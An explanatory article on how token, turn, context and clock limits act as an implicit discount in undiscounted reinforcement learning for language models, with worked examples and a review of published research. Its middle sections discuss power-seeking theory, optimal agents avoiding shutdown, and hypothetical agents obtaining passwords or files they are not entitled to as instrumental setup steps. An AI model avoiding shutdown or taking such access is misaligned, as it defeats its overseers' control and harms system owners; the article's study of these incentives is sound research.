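# Token budgets, turn limits and truncation penalties as the cost of time in undiscounted language-model training

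## How a language model is trained by reward, and where time enters

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries a task, receives a score for the result, and changes slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Much of models' recent improvement in solving mathematics problems, writing programs and using tools came from this stage.

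Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it takes to arrive. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that recent work on language models drops this assumption, so a reward at the end of a long piece of work counts as much as an early one. Time still matters because developers cap how much text a model may write, how many actions it may take and how long it may run, and they choose what score to give an attempt that reaches a cap. These choices set the cost of time, which need not take the same form as a discount factor.

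### Attempts, turns and the final score

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it uses the prompt and all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An attempt (also called a trajectory, rollout or episode) is everything the model generates and observes on one try at a task. For a mathematics problem, an attempt is a single piece of writing. An agent is a model that uses tools to interact with an environment. It sends a command, a computer runs the command, and the output is added to the text. A turn is one message or action from the model together with the environment's reply.

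Attempts vary widely in length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, gives a figure of about 500 tokens for an easy school-level problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The text of an attempt must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. When the text outgrows the window, the training software must either end the attempt or drop or condense the older text.

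An attempt can end because the model finishes, either by emitting a marker that closes its answer or, in some agent environments, by taking an action that declares the task complete. It can also end because it reaches a limit, which is called truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the task has reached, from truncation, which depends only on the time used.

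In the kind of training discussed here, a program then scores the attempt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checkers. One compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and another runs tests on the code that the model wrote. (Developers also use scores from models trained on human preferences, or from a language model acting as judge.) The result is normally a terminal reward, a single number given at the end of the attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with zero reward at every earlier step.

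### How the score changes the model

The score changes the model through a policy-gradient update, a small adjustment to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output probabilities). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expected reward, which training tries to raise. The expected reward depends on how probable each attempt is under the current model and on the reward it earns. The reward of a given attempt is fixed, so training can only shift the probabilities. The environment's replies play no direct part in the calculation, because the chance that a given command produces a given output does not depend on the model's parameters.

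In a common form, the update compares several attempts at the same task:

$$
\hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigl(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}\bigr)
$$

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, R_i is the reward of attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and L_i is the number of tokens the model generated in attempt i. The last part is the direction to move the parameters to make token a more likely after the preceding text s. For each attempt, the training step subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and multiplies the difference by the change that would make that attempt's tokens more likely. It then averages the results over the group and moves the parameters a little way in that direction.

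The formula subtracts the group's average reward, called the group baseline. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

The update gives every token in an attempt the same weight, regardless of its position. If a successful agent read a file at turn 2 and made the decisive edit at turn 60, the update uses the same weight to make both actions more likely. This method is crude. Zhang points out that in a failed attempt, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The weight also doesn't depend on the attempt's length, so a success after 2,000 tokens and one after 40,000 both get +0.75.

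Implementation details can upset that second property. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the DeepSeek method that made group baselines popular, divides each attempt's sum by the attempt's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives short correct answers a larger push per token than long correct ones, and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones. Training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, even though the reward has no length term. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with a scaling step based on the spread of rewards in the group, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. They call the corrected method Dr. GRPO, and the formula above is its basic form.

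### The discount factor

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value.

With a terminal reward, γ can shrink only the final score, and shrinks it more the later it comes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of an agent that must find its way to a goal and gets +1 on arrival. Without discounting, the agent has no incentive to arrive sooner, whereas discounting makes every wasted step lower the return. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when attempts can end early, discounting may favour the faster of two strategies that succeed equally often, while γ = 1 maximises only the probability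 of success.

The effect of discounting depends heavily on what counts as a step. Over the 64 turns of the SWE-bench agents above, γ = 0.99 per turn would leave about 53% of the reward. Applied per token over 131,000 tokens, the same γ would leave almost none.

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and that using a lower value to mildly encourage short answers remains largely unexplored. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) follows the usual practice, training agents on puzzle games and a simulated web shop with γ = 1.0. It limited time instead through turn and action budgets for each environment, a cap of 400 tokens per response in the puzzles, and a context window of 8,192 tokens in the shop.

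### Setup steps

A setup step earns no reward itself but raises the chance of success later. For example, a model might read a codebase before editing it. It might also write a small tool that tests each change automatically, which may take ten turns and is worthwhile only if there are many changes to test.

Discounting makes such steps harder to justify. Suppose an agent passes the tests half the time, and ten extra turns of reading would raise that to 54%. At γ = 1 the reading is worth doing, and would be even if it raised the success rate only to 50.1%. At γ = 0.99 per turn, ten more turns multiply the expected reward by about 0.90, so a 54% success rate is equivalent to 49% without the extra turns. The reading would need to raise the success rate above 55% to be worth doing.

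Safety researchers worry about another kind of setup step, such as obtaining a password that opens more of a computer system, securing extra computing power, or copying a file the agent isn't supposed to have. None of these is the task itself, but each would help with many tasks, so training on many different tasks could repeatedly reinforce the same habit. Researchers call such aims instrumental, meaning that they are useful for almost any end. The steps are often slow and their benefits come late, so a penalty for delay can affect whether training reinforces them.

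### Why the price of delay matters for power-seeking

The best-known formal treatment is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and study what an optimal agent would do under most possible reward functions. In their example, an agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, and the region on the right offers more ways to continue than the one on the left. With γ = 0 only the next state counts, so if rewards are assigned to states at random, left and right are equally likely to be best. When later rewards also count, the larger region has an advantage.

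The tendency to seek power depends only partly on the discount factor γ. Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor, but they require symmetries that few environments have. The broadest results are for γ = 1, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that with γ close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that short-sighted agents may gather power that is useful soon, while far-sighted agents may gather power that is useful later.

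*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to agents that have learned a goal in training, and its proof shows the role of the discount factor γ. An agent can collect the reward of a shutdown state only once, but if it can stay in a state, it can collect that state's reward repeatedly, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.5, staying in a state is better than a shutdown with the same reward per visit only if the agent can reach that state at least as soon as it could shut down. At γ = 0.99, the state can be up to 458 steps further away. As γ rises, staying becomes better than shutdown for more states, and a larger share of the goals compatible with the agent's training favours avoiding shutdown.

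This applies to a language model less than the shared symbol suggests. In Turner and colleagues' paper, γ = 1 stands for the long-run average reward of an agent that never stops, whereas a language model's attempt ends and gets one score, so staying in operation earns nothing by itself. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the agent's past behaviour, and that the new situation is entirely unlike training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reward functions in the first place. He argues that a fact about most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards is little evidence of what an agent with particular rewards will do. His example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour going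 there, but hardly anyone would predict that an agent will. He adds that Turner and colleagues leave the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources as a conjecture.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out reading the theorems as a prediction that undiscounted training produces power-hungry models. A narrower point still follows from the arithmetic of the ten extra turns. With a terminal reward and γ = 1, any slow step that raises the chance of success raises the objective, whether the step is reading documentation or getting hold of someone's password. A discount would make many such steps lower the objective instead. If nothing else in training penalizes delay, the model loses no reward by taking the time for either kind of step.

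### What still charges for time

With γ = 1, training can still penalize time through a sharp budget, which leaves the reward intact up to a limit and removes all of it beyond, or through a graded penalty, which grows with every extra step. Developers have tried both. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, do not discount, and say that any pressure to finish early therefore comes from the budget and the penalties around it. Among the rewards they compare, one gives full credit for a success within the budget and none for a success beyond it, and another makes a deduction from the first action onwards.

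The candidates are these:

- limits on tokens, turns, context or clock time in one attempt;
- the score for an attempt that a limit cuts short, or the decision to leave that attempt out of the update (masking);
- soft penalties, deductions that grow with length, of which the best known belongs to a training method called DAPO;
- a disclosed budget, meaning a limit that the prompt states to the model, often with the amount remaining;
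- division by length inside the update, as in GRPO.

A plain turn limit rewards a success one turn before the cap as much as a success at turn 5, which makes it look like the clearest case of a sharp budget. An extra turn early on can still raise the chance of hitting the cap later, because the number of turns a task needs varies between attempts.

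## How much a fixed cutoff charges for a slow step

A turn limit and a discount factor both make the value of a success depend on how long it took, so one can compare them as functions of length. Suppose the limit is B turns, a truncated attempt earns zero, and a successful attempt takes L turns. The value of the success under the limit, and under a discount with no limit, is

$$
V_{\text{limit}}(L)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L\le B\\ 0 & \text{if } L>B\end{cases}
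\qquad\qquad
V_{\gamma}(L)=\gamma^{L}
$$

A limit of B turns gives a reward a weight of 1 up to turn B and 0 after that, whereas discounting reduces the weight by the same proportion at every turn and never quite brings it to 0.

In the theoretical paper *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) treat a limit as a form of discounting called a fixed lifetime, which gives full weight to every reward before the end and none to any reward after it. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a model stops at its first correct solution and gets a fixed reward, the objective under a token limit depends only on the probability of solving the problem within that limit.

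### When the length of the task is certain

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time at a task that takes 40 turns, and the limit is 100 turns. Another 30 turns of setup, such as reading the code and writing a test script, would raise its success rate to 63%. The attempt would then take 70 turns, which is still within the limit, so the setup is worth doing because it raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.63.

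With γ = 0.99 per turn and no turn limit, the 40-turn attempt has an expected return of 0.60 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.40. The 70-turn attempt has an expected return of 0.63 × 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.31, so the setup lowers the return. The setup would have to raise the success rate to 81% to match the 40-turn attempt, because thirty extra turns multiply the reward by 0.74 however long the rest of the task is.

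Seventy turns of setup bring the attempt to 110 turns, which is past the limit, so it gets no reward even if the setup makes success certain. Under the discount, certain success at turn 110 would still be worth 0.33. The limit therefore doesn't reduce the reward for the first 60 turns of setup, but the 61st reduces it to zero.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares the logs of three coding agents on SWE-bench and describes one that lost a task in roughly this way. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, had a bug that made it ignore the user's list of files to skip when it searched folders recursively. An agent called Prometheus worked out from the code alone that Pylint applied the list too late, and planned a change to the right function. It then kept gathering information about how Pylint handles its settings, hit a limit and never wrote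 the patch. Another agent, OpenHands, started from the same hypothesis and fixed the bug with one large edit.

Even where a limit does not penalize setup, the incentive to do it can be weak. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so a difference between success rates of 60% and 63% is hard to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 2,100 attempts with setup and 2,100 without. Training may therefore be slow to reinforce setup, and a side effect such as GRPO's division by length could outweigh the three-point gain.

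### When the length is uncertain

Real tasks vary in length. Across the three agents that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied, failed attempts were consistently longer than successful ones and varied more in length. An agent deciding at turn 5 whether to write a test script doesn't know whether the rest of the work will take 30 turns or 90.

Let F(x) be the probability that a successful attempt without setup finishes within x turns, and let f(x) be the matching density, roughly the probability that it finishes at turn x. If setup adds k turns, the attempt fits under the limit only if the rest of the work takes at most B − k turns. Its expected reward is p·F(B − k), where p is the chance of success with unlimited time. One more turn lowers that by about p·f(B − k). The fraction lost, which is the implied discount rate, is therefore

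$$
r(k)=\frac{f(B-k)}{F(B-k)}
$$

Statisticians call this ratio the reversed hazard rate. *Some More Properties of the Unit-Gompertz Distribution* (2020) defines it in terms of the chance that an event happened just before time x, given that it happened by time x. Among attempts that would finish within a turn limit, it is the share that would finish on the last allowed turn. One more turn of setup makes exactly those attempts exceed the limit.

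The corresponding rate for a discount factor is constant, 1% a turn at γ = 0.99, while the rate for a turn limit depends on how many turns the agent has already added. The table assumes that episode lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 60 turns and a standard deviation of 15, that the limit is 100 turns, and that the agent succeeds 60% of the time if it has enough turns.

| Setup turns (k) | Chance that a success still fits | Implied discount rate per turn | Success rate needed to justify setup, limit of 100 | Success rate needed, γ = 0.99 |
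|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.08% | – | – |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.37% | 61% | 66% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 1.20% | 66% | 73% |
| 30 | 74.8% | 2.85% | 80% | 81% |
| 40 | 50.0% | 5.32% | over 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 25.2% | 8.43% | over 100% | 99% |

The first extra turn reduces the expected reward by about 0.08%. After 30 extra turns, another turn reduces it by about 2.9%, and after 50, by about 8.4%. The limit is all or nothing for each attempt, but the expected loss rises gradually because each added turn pushes a few more attempts past the limit. The loss per turn passes 1% at about 18 extra turns, so the limit is more lenient per turn than γ = 0.99 before that point and harsher after it. For 30 turns of setup, the two require almost the same success rate, 80% and 81%. Under the limit, more than 36 turns of setup would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

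This changes the conclusion of the earlier example. Thirty turns of setup that raise success from 60% to 63% now lower the expected reward from about 0.60 to 0.47. That drop assumes the average length also rises from 40 turns to 60. If the average stays at 40, with the same standard deviation of 15, the setup raises the reward from 0.60 to 0.62 and remains worthwhile. How much the extra turns reduce the reward depends on the slack, meaning the gap between the limit and the lengths that successful attempts usually reach, so a developer can't determine it from the limit alone.

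How abruptly the implied rate rises depends on the spread of lengths. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of only 5, the rate is about 0.003% after 20 extra turns and 16% after 40, which is close to a hard threshold. A standard deviation of 15 gives 1.2% and 5.3% at the same points. A long right tail makes the rise more gradual still. If lengths are lognormal, meaning their logarithm is normally distributed, with a median of 50 turns and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, about 8% of successes overrun 100 turns even with no setup. The implied rate then goes from 0.33% at the start to 1.2% after 30 extra turns and 3.2% after 50. That is still a tenfold rise, whereas a discount factor keeps the rate constant.

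For most plausible distributions, the implied rate climbs with each added setup turn, because adding turns shrinks B − k and f(x)/F(x) falls as x grows. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) collects results on when this ratio falls steadily, which it does for the normal and lognormal distributions and for any distribution whose density only declines. *Some More Properties of the Unit-Gompertz Distribution* cites a 1998 proof that the ratio can't increase over the whole range for a quantity that is never negative, such as length. A limit could imitate a constant discount only if F grew exponentially right up to the limit, so that more successes finished at each turn than at the turn before. That is unlikely for tasks with a comfortable limit.

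To compute the rate for a real training run, F has to describe only successful attempts. Failures tend to be longer, but cutting one off removes no reward because it would have scored zero anyway, so using the lengths of all attempts would overstate the reward lost to setup. Using successes logged under the limit itself would understate it, because any success that would have needed more than B turns is missing from the log. Running a batch of attempts with a much looser limit avoids this.

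The other caution is that k is the net number of turns added. If a test script takes ten turns to write and saves fifteen turns of checking by hand, k is −5, and writing it is worthwhile under a limit or a discount even if the success rate doesn't change.

### A limit the model cannot see

The limit, rather than the task, can be uncertain. Suppose the training software draws the limit B at random for each attempt and doesn't tell the model. A success of length L earns 1 if B ≥ L and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is P(B ≥ L).

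Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, prove a general version of this for rewards that can arrive at any step. A reward at step h counts only in attempts that last at least h steps, so its average weight is the probability of lasting that long. Maximising the undiscounted sum of rewards over attempts of random length H is therefore the same as maximising a discounted sum over an endless attempt, with P(H ≥ h) as the discount. They also show that some distribution of lengths reproduces any discount whose weights never increase with time and have a finite sum.

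The shape of the discount then depends on how the software draws the limit. The table shows the average value of a success that takes 40, 70 or 110 turns.

| Rule for the hidden limit | 40 turns | 70 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any whole number from 1 to 100, equally likely | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Any whole number from 81 to 120, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
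| 1% chance of ending the attempt before each turn | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

If the limit is fixed, P(B ≥ L) is the step function again. If the limit is spread evenly over a range, P(B ≥ L) falls in a straight line from the start of the range. If the chance of being cut off is the same at every turn, B has a geometric distribution and P(B ≥ L) is exactly γ^L, where γ is the chance of surviving each turn. (If the first turn is always safe, the value is γ^(L−1), which makes no difference to any comparison.) Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a philosophical justification for ordinary discounting, since an agent that will die with probability 1 − γ at each step, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, ought to discount by γ. A developer could apply this literally to a language model, ending each attempt with a 1% chance per turn to get the effect of γ = 0.99 without changing the reward.

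Wachi and colleagues already use a straight-line reward to favour early solutions. A solution found at token T earns H − T + 1, where H is the token limit, and the reward is zero if the model finds none in time. Dividing by H gives the average pass-or-fail score for that solution when the software picks a hidden limit uniformly at random from 1 to H. So a graded reward with a fixed limit and a pass-or-fail score with a random hidden limit set the same objective. The second is noisier because it gives 0 or 1 at random, while the first gives the average every time.

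A limit drawn evenly from 1 to 100 turns strongly discourages slow steps. In the example with 40 turns of work and 30 turns of setup, skipping the setup gives a 0.60 chance of success and a 0.61 chance of finishing within the limit, for an expected reward of 0.37. Doing the setup raises the first chance to 0.63 but lowers the second to 0.31, for an expected reward of 0.20. Even a setup that made success certain would earn only 0.31. One more turn reduces the remaining expected reward by 1.6% at turn 40, 3.2% at turn 70 and 100% at turn 100, compared with 1% at every turn under the geometric rule. Drawing the limit from 81 to 120 instead makes the cutoff gradual, but the setup still doesn't reduce the expected reward, because the 70 turns always fit.

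Developers can create a hidden random limit on turns without meaning to. Under a clock-time limit, the number of turns an agent gets depends on how long its commands take to run. Under a token limit, it depends on how much text the environment sends back. An agent that can't predict either one faces an uncertain number of turns, even though the developer set a fixed limit.

An agent under a hidden random limit also has no reason to revise its plans just because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plan in every environment exactly when the weights it later gives to rewards are its original weights multiplied by a constant. Surviving to turn t divides every remaining weight P(B ≥ L) by the same number, P(B ≥ t), so the condition holds. It also holds for a fixed limit, but it fails for an agent that always looks a constant number of steps ahead. In their example,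 an agent with a two-step horizon can collect a reward now or a slightly larger one by waiting a step. It plans to wait once and then collect, but it faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits forever.

### Telling the model the limit

The equivalence with discounting holds only if the agent does not know the length of the attempt while it is under way, as Mandal and colleagues specify. If the software states the limit at the start, the model can choose a different plan for each limit, and the value of a success under each one is again the step function.

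Suppose the software sets the limit at 50 or 100 turns with equal probability, for the same task of 40 turns with 30 optional turns of setup. If the limit is hidden, skipping the setup earns 0.60, while doing it earns 0.63 only when the limit is 100, or 0.315 on average. The agent should therefore always skip it. If the prompt states the limit, the agent can skip the setup when the limit is 50 and do it when the limit is 100, for an average of 0.615. So a random limit that the model knows discourages slow preparation only when the preparation doesn't fit.

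Recent work on budgets for agents mostly uses disclosed limits. Lamb and colleagues draw a random budget for each attempt and show the model the total and the remaining amount at every turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses prompts that state the maximum number of turns, the number completed and the number left, and gives zero reward to attempts that exhaust the budget without success. That rule produces the step function, as do some of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compare, but others make deductions that grow gradually before or after the budget runs out. Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it. The untrained models that Lamb and colleagues tested struggled to succeed within their budgets even when shown the remaining amount.

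### Payoffs that come after the limit

With a limit of 100 turns, a payoff at turn 101 is worth nothing, whatever its size. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a payoff 300 turns away keeps about 5% of its value, so a large enough payoff could still justify waiting.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead it looks, as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the discount's remaining weight. If the fraction is 5%, an agent with γ = 0.99 always has an effective horizon of 299 steps. An agent with a fixed horizon of 100 steps starts with an effective horizon of 95, which shrinks as the limit approaches and is 38 after 60 steps.

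Suppose an agent spends 20 turns obtaining a password, the kind of setup step that worries safety researchers. If the password is useful only in later attempts at other tasks, training under a limit gives the agent no direct reason to obtain it, because the update multiplies the tokens of an attempt by that attempt's own reward. The 20 turns also bring the agent closer to the limit. If the password helps within the same attempt and the agent has turns to spare, obtaining it barely reduces the reward, whereas a discount of 0.99 would reduce it by 18%. A limit is therefore stricter than a discount about very distant payoffs and more lenient about nearer ones, and an agent with a generous limit does most of its preparation for the nearer ones.

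### Experiments with agents that can and cannot see the time

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested how time limits affect agents, in this case small programs that played simple games and controlled simulated robots. Most of the agents learned through a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come from a given situation. After each step, training moves the prediction for the previous situation towards the reward just received plus the prediction for the new one.

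Their simplest test was a grid containing two goals, with rewards of 50 and 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the total reward, and staying put subtracted nothing. The agent started in a random cell, and the attempt ended when it reached a goal or after 3 steps.

An agent whose input included the remaining time learned the best behaviour for a 3-step attempt. It walked to the closest goal if it had enough steps and otherwise stayed where it was, which avoided the penalty for moving. An agent without that input always set off for the closest goal, even when it couldn't get there.

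The second agent made its mistake because it estimated values wrongly. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, the reward minus the cost of the move. From a cell further away, the agent had one, two or three steps left equally often and couldn't tell these cases apart. One time in three, the attempt ended right after the move, and the agent recorded a loss of 1. Two times in three, the attempt went on, and the update added the value of the next cell, so the goal's value spread to cells further away. Under Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell two moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 31, a cell three moves away about 20, and a cell four moves away about 12. The agent can't make four moves in a 3-step attempt, so the true value of setting off for the goal from there is negative.

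Pardo and colleagues then changed the training so that, when time ran out, it added the value estimate for the cell the agent had reached, as if the attempt had continued. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The agent trained this way headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best behaviour when there is no limit, although none of its attempts had lasted more than 3 steps.

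So the same 3-step attempts led to a strict budget, a confused habit or no time cost at all, depending on whether the agent could see the time step and how training handled the cutoff.

Some of this carries over to language models, but the leak does not, at least for the group-baseline update described earlier, because that update uses the complete reward of each attempt instead of a chain of predictions. Pardo and colleagues note that such methods don't suffer from the leak, but that an agent trained with them can still need to know the time. In their Last Moment problem, the agent sits in a safe place and can jump once. Jumping earns 1, but the agent then loses 1 at every step until the attempt ends. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell which step is the last can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

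A language model is in a better position than that agent because the text it reads contains all its earlier turns. Pardo and colleagues point out that when the limit never varies, the elapsed time is enough to infer the remaining time. A model always trained with the same turn limit could in principle count its turns and learn the limit without being told. If the limit varies between attempts, counting turns doesn't reveal it, and the model faces the random hidden limit described above.

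An agent that can see how much time remains should also adjust how much risk it takes. In the game Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow queue and has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time, which ends the attempt with no reward. With plenty of time, staying in the queue will almost certainly get the agent to the exit. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying only 50%. The agent that could see the remaining time learned to switch between the two as time ran out, whereas agents that couldn't see it settled on a fixed mix of the two for each position in the queue. Similarly, a coding agent near its turn limit might submit an untested fix because it has no turns left to test it. Discounting without a cutoff doesn't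 create this rush at the end, because each extra step reduces the reward by the same proportion at turn 99 as at turn 9.

Pardo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated robot tasks, training them with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that relies on a value estimate. With γ = 0.99, the agent without a clock often kept up at first and then stopped improving. As it got better, it reached the time limit more often, and identical observations led to inconsistent returns. With γ = 1, the agent without a clock often diverged because it was adding up undiscounted rewards over different amounts of remaining time. Seeing the remaining time improved both performance and stability. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the agent with a clock learned to gain distance by leaping at the very end of its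 300 steps, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

That leap is sensible if the robot's task really lasts 300 steps, and a mistake if the limit exists only to keep training attempts short. In the second case, continuing the value estimate past the cutoff worked well. A Hopper agent trained this way on attempts of just 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) significantly improved results with the same change, using a different training method, TD3, and a different physics simulator. The gains were largest for two simulated robots that reached the time limit more readily than the others.

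Towers and colleagues illustrate the choice with a racing game. If the software treats the end of the last lap as the end of the task, a car about to crash just past the finish line loses nothing, so the agent learns to drive at full speed. If the software treats it as truncation and continues the value estimate, the agent learns to drive as though the race were still going, which is slower within the measured laps but safer beyond them.

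For a language model, continuing the value estimate past the cutoff would remove most of the penalty that a limit puts on slow steps, because an unfinished attempt would get credit for how promising its position was. That requires a component that can judge an unfinished attempt. Training with a group baseline has none, because the baseline is the group's average reward, which is the same for every attempt in the group however close each one was to success. PPO does have one, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* trains some of its agents with PPO, but the paper sets the estimate to zero when the budget runs out, just as it does when the task ends. That suits an agent that will work under the same stated budget in use. But if a developer caps training attempts at 100 turns only to save computing power and then lets the finished agent run for 500,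 setting the estimate to zero at turn 100 trains the agent for a deadline it won't face, as in the Hopper experiment.

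## Setting the limit: tokens, turns, context and clock time

A developer who limits each training attempt has to decide what to count, how much to allow, and whether to change the limit during training. The unit matters because different setup steps use different resources.

### What to count

A token limit caps how much text the model writes. A turn limit caps the number of actions it takes, regardless of their length. A context limit caps the total text in the attempt, including the environment's replies, unless the software condenses older text. A clock limit caps elapsed time, including the time commands take to run.

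The table shows how much of each limit three setup steps would use. It assumes a coding agent with limits of 32,000 generated tokens, 100 turns, 128,000 tokens of context and two hours. The model writes 50 tokens a second, and each file is 2,000 tokens long.

| Setup step | Generated tokens | Turns | Context | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an 8,000-token plan in one turn | 25% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
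| Reading ten files, one command each | 3% | 10% | 16% | under 1% |
| Running a 20-minute test suite once | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 17% |

A token limit mainly restricts long thinking, a turn limit many small actions, a context limit reading, and a clock limit the use of slow tools.

An attempt ends when any one of these limits runs out, so the implied discount rate comes almost entirely from the limit with the least slack. An agent that normally uses 90 of its 100 turns, and half of everything else, can write the plan at almost no risk. Reading the ten files one at a time would bring it to its last turn. Reading all ten with one command would use just as much context but only one turn.

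Clock time is the hardest of the four to plan around, because it doesn't appear in the text unless the software adds it. How long a command takes also depends on how busy the machine is, so one of two identical attempts can finish within a clock limit while the other exceeds it.

### How high to set it

Published token limits for a single written answer vary at least eightfold. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describe mathematics training that began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K), *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a run that began at 24K, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) argues for 64K from the start. The limits for two mathematics agents that use tools, *rStar2-Agent* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025), rose during training.

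| Run | First limit | Later limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 8K tokens | 16K |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | 8K tokens | 16K, 24K, 32K |
| *rStar2-Agent* | 8K tokens | 12K |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 24K tokens | 32K, 40K |
| *GLM-4.5* (smaller test model) | 64K tokens | none |
| *AgentMath* | 48K of context, 48 tool calls | 72K and 72, then 96K and 96 |

Agents that operate a computer get more turns. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a Linux terminal for 300 or more turns per task.

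The cost of time under a limit depends largely on how long the attempts are relative to that limit. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, nearly three times an 8K limit. In contrast, *RollPacker* (2025) measured training runs with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, under a 16K limit and found that three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens. A typical answer could have grown tenfold without reaching the limit, although the longest answers did reach it.

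Those longest answers are the reason not to set every limit very high. In the *RollPacker* measurements, generating attempts took about 70% of the time in each training step. The update had to wait for the whole batch, so processors that had finished their short answers sat idle until the last long one ended.

To find where a limit starts to matter, one can run attempts with a very loose limit and count how many would have succeeded under a tighter one. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of desktop work in programs such as Blender, a 3D modelling tool. The model Kimi-K2.6 had up to 300 steps per task, where a step is one action such as a click. It completed 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100. On the standard tasks, which have a single fixed instruction, the figure reached 34.9% at 150 steps and 35.7% at 181. No task succeeded after step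 200.

This curve gives the implied discount rate directly. If F(B) is the share of tasks completed within B steps, the average rate between two limits is

$$
\bar r=\frac{\ln F(B_2)-\ln F(B_1)}{B_2-B_1}
$$

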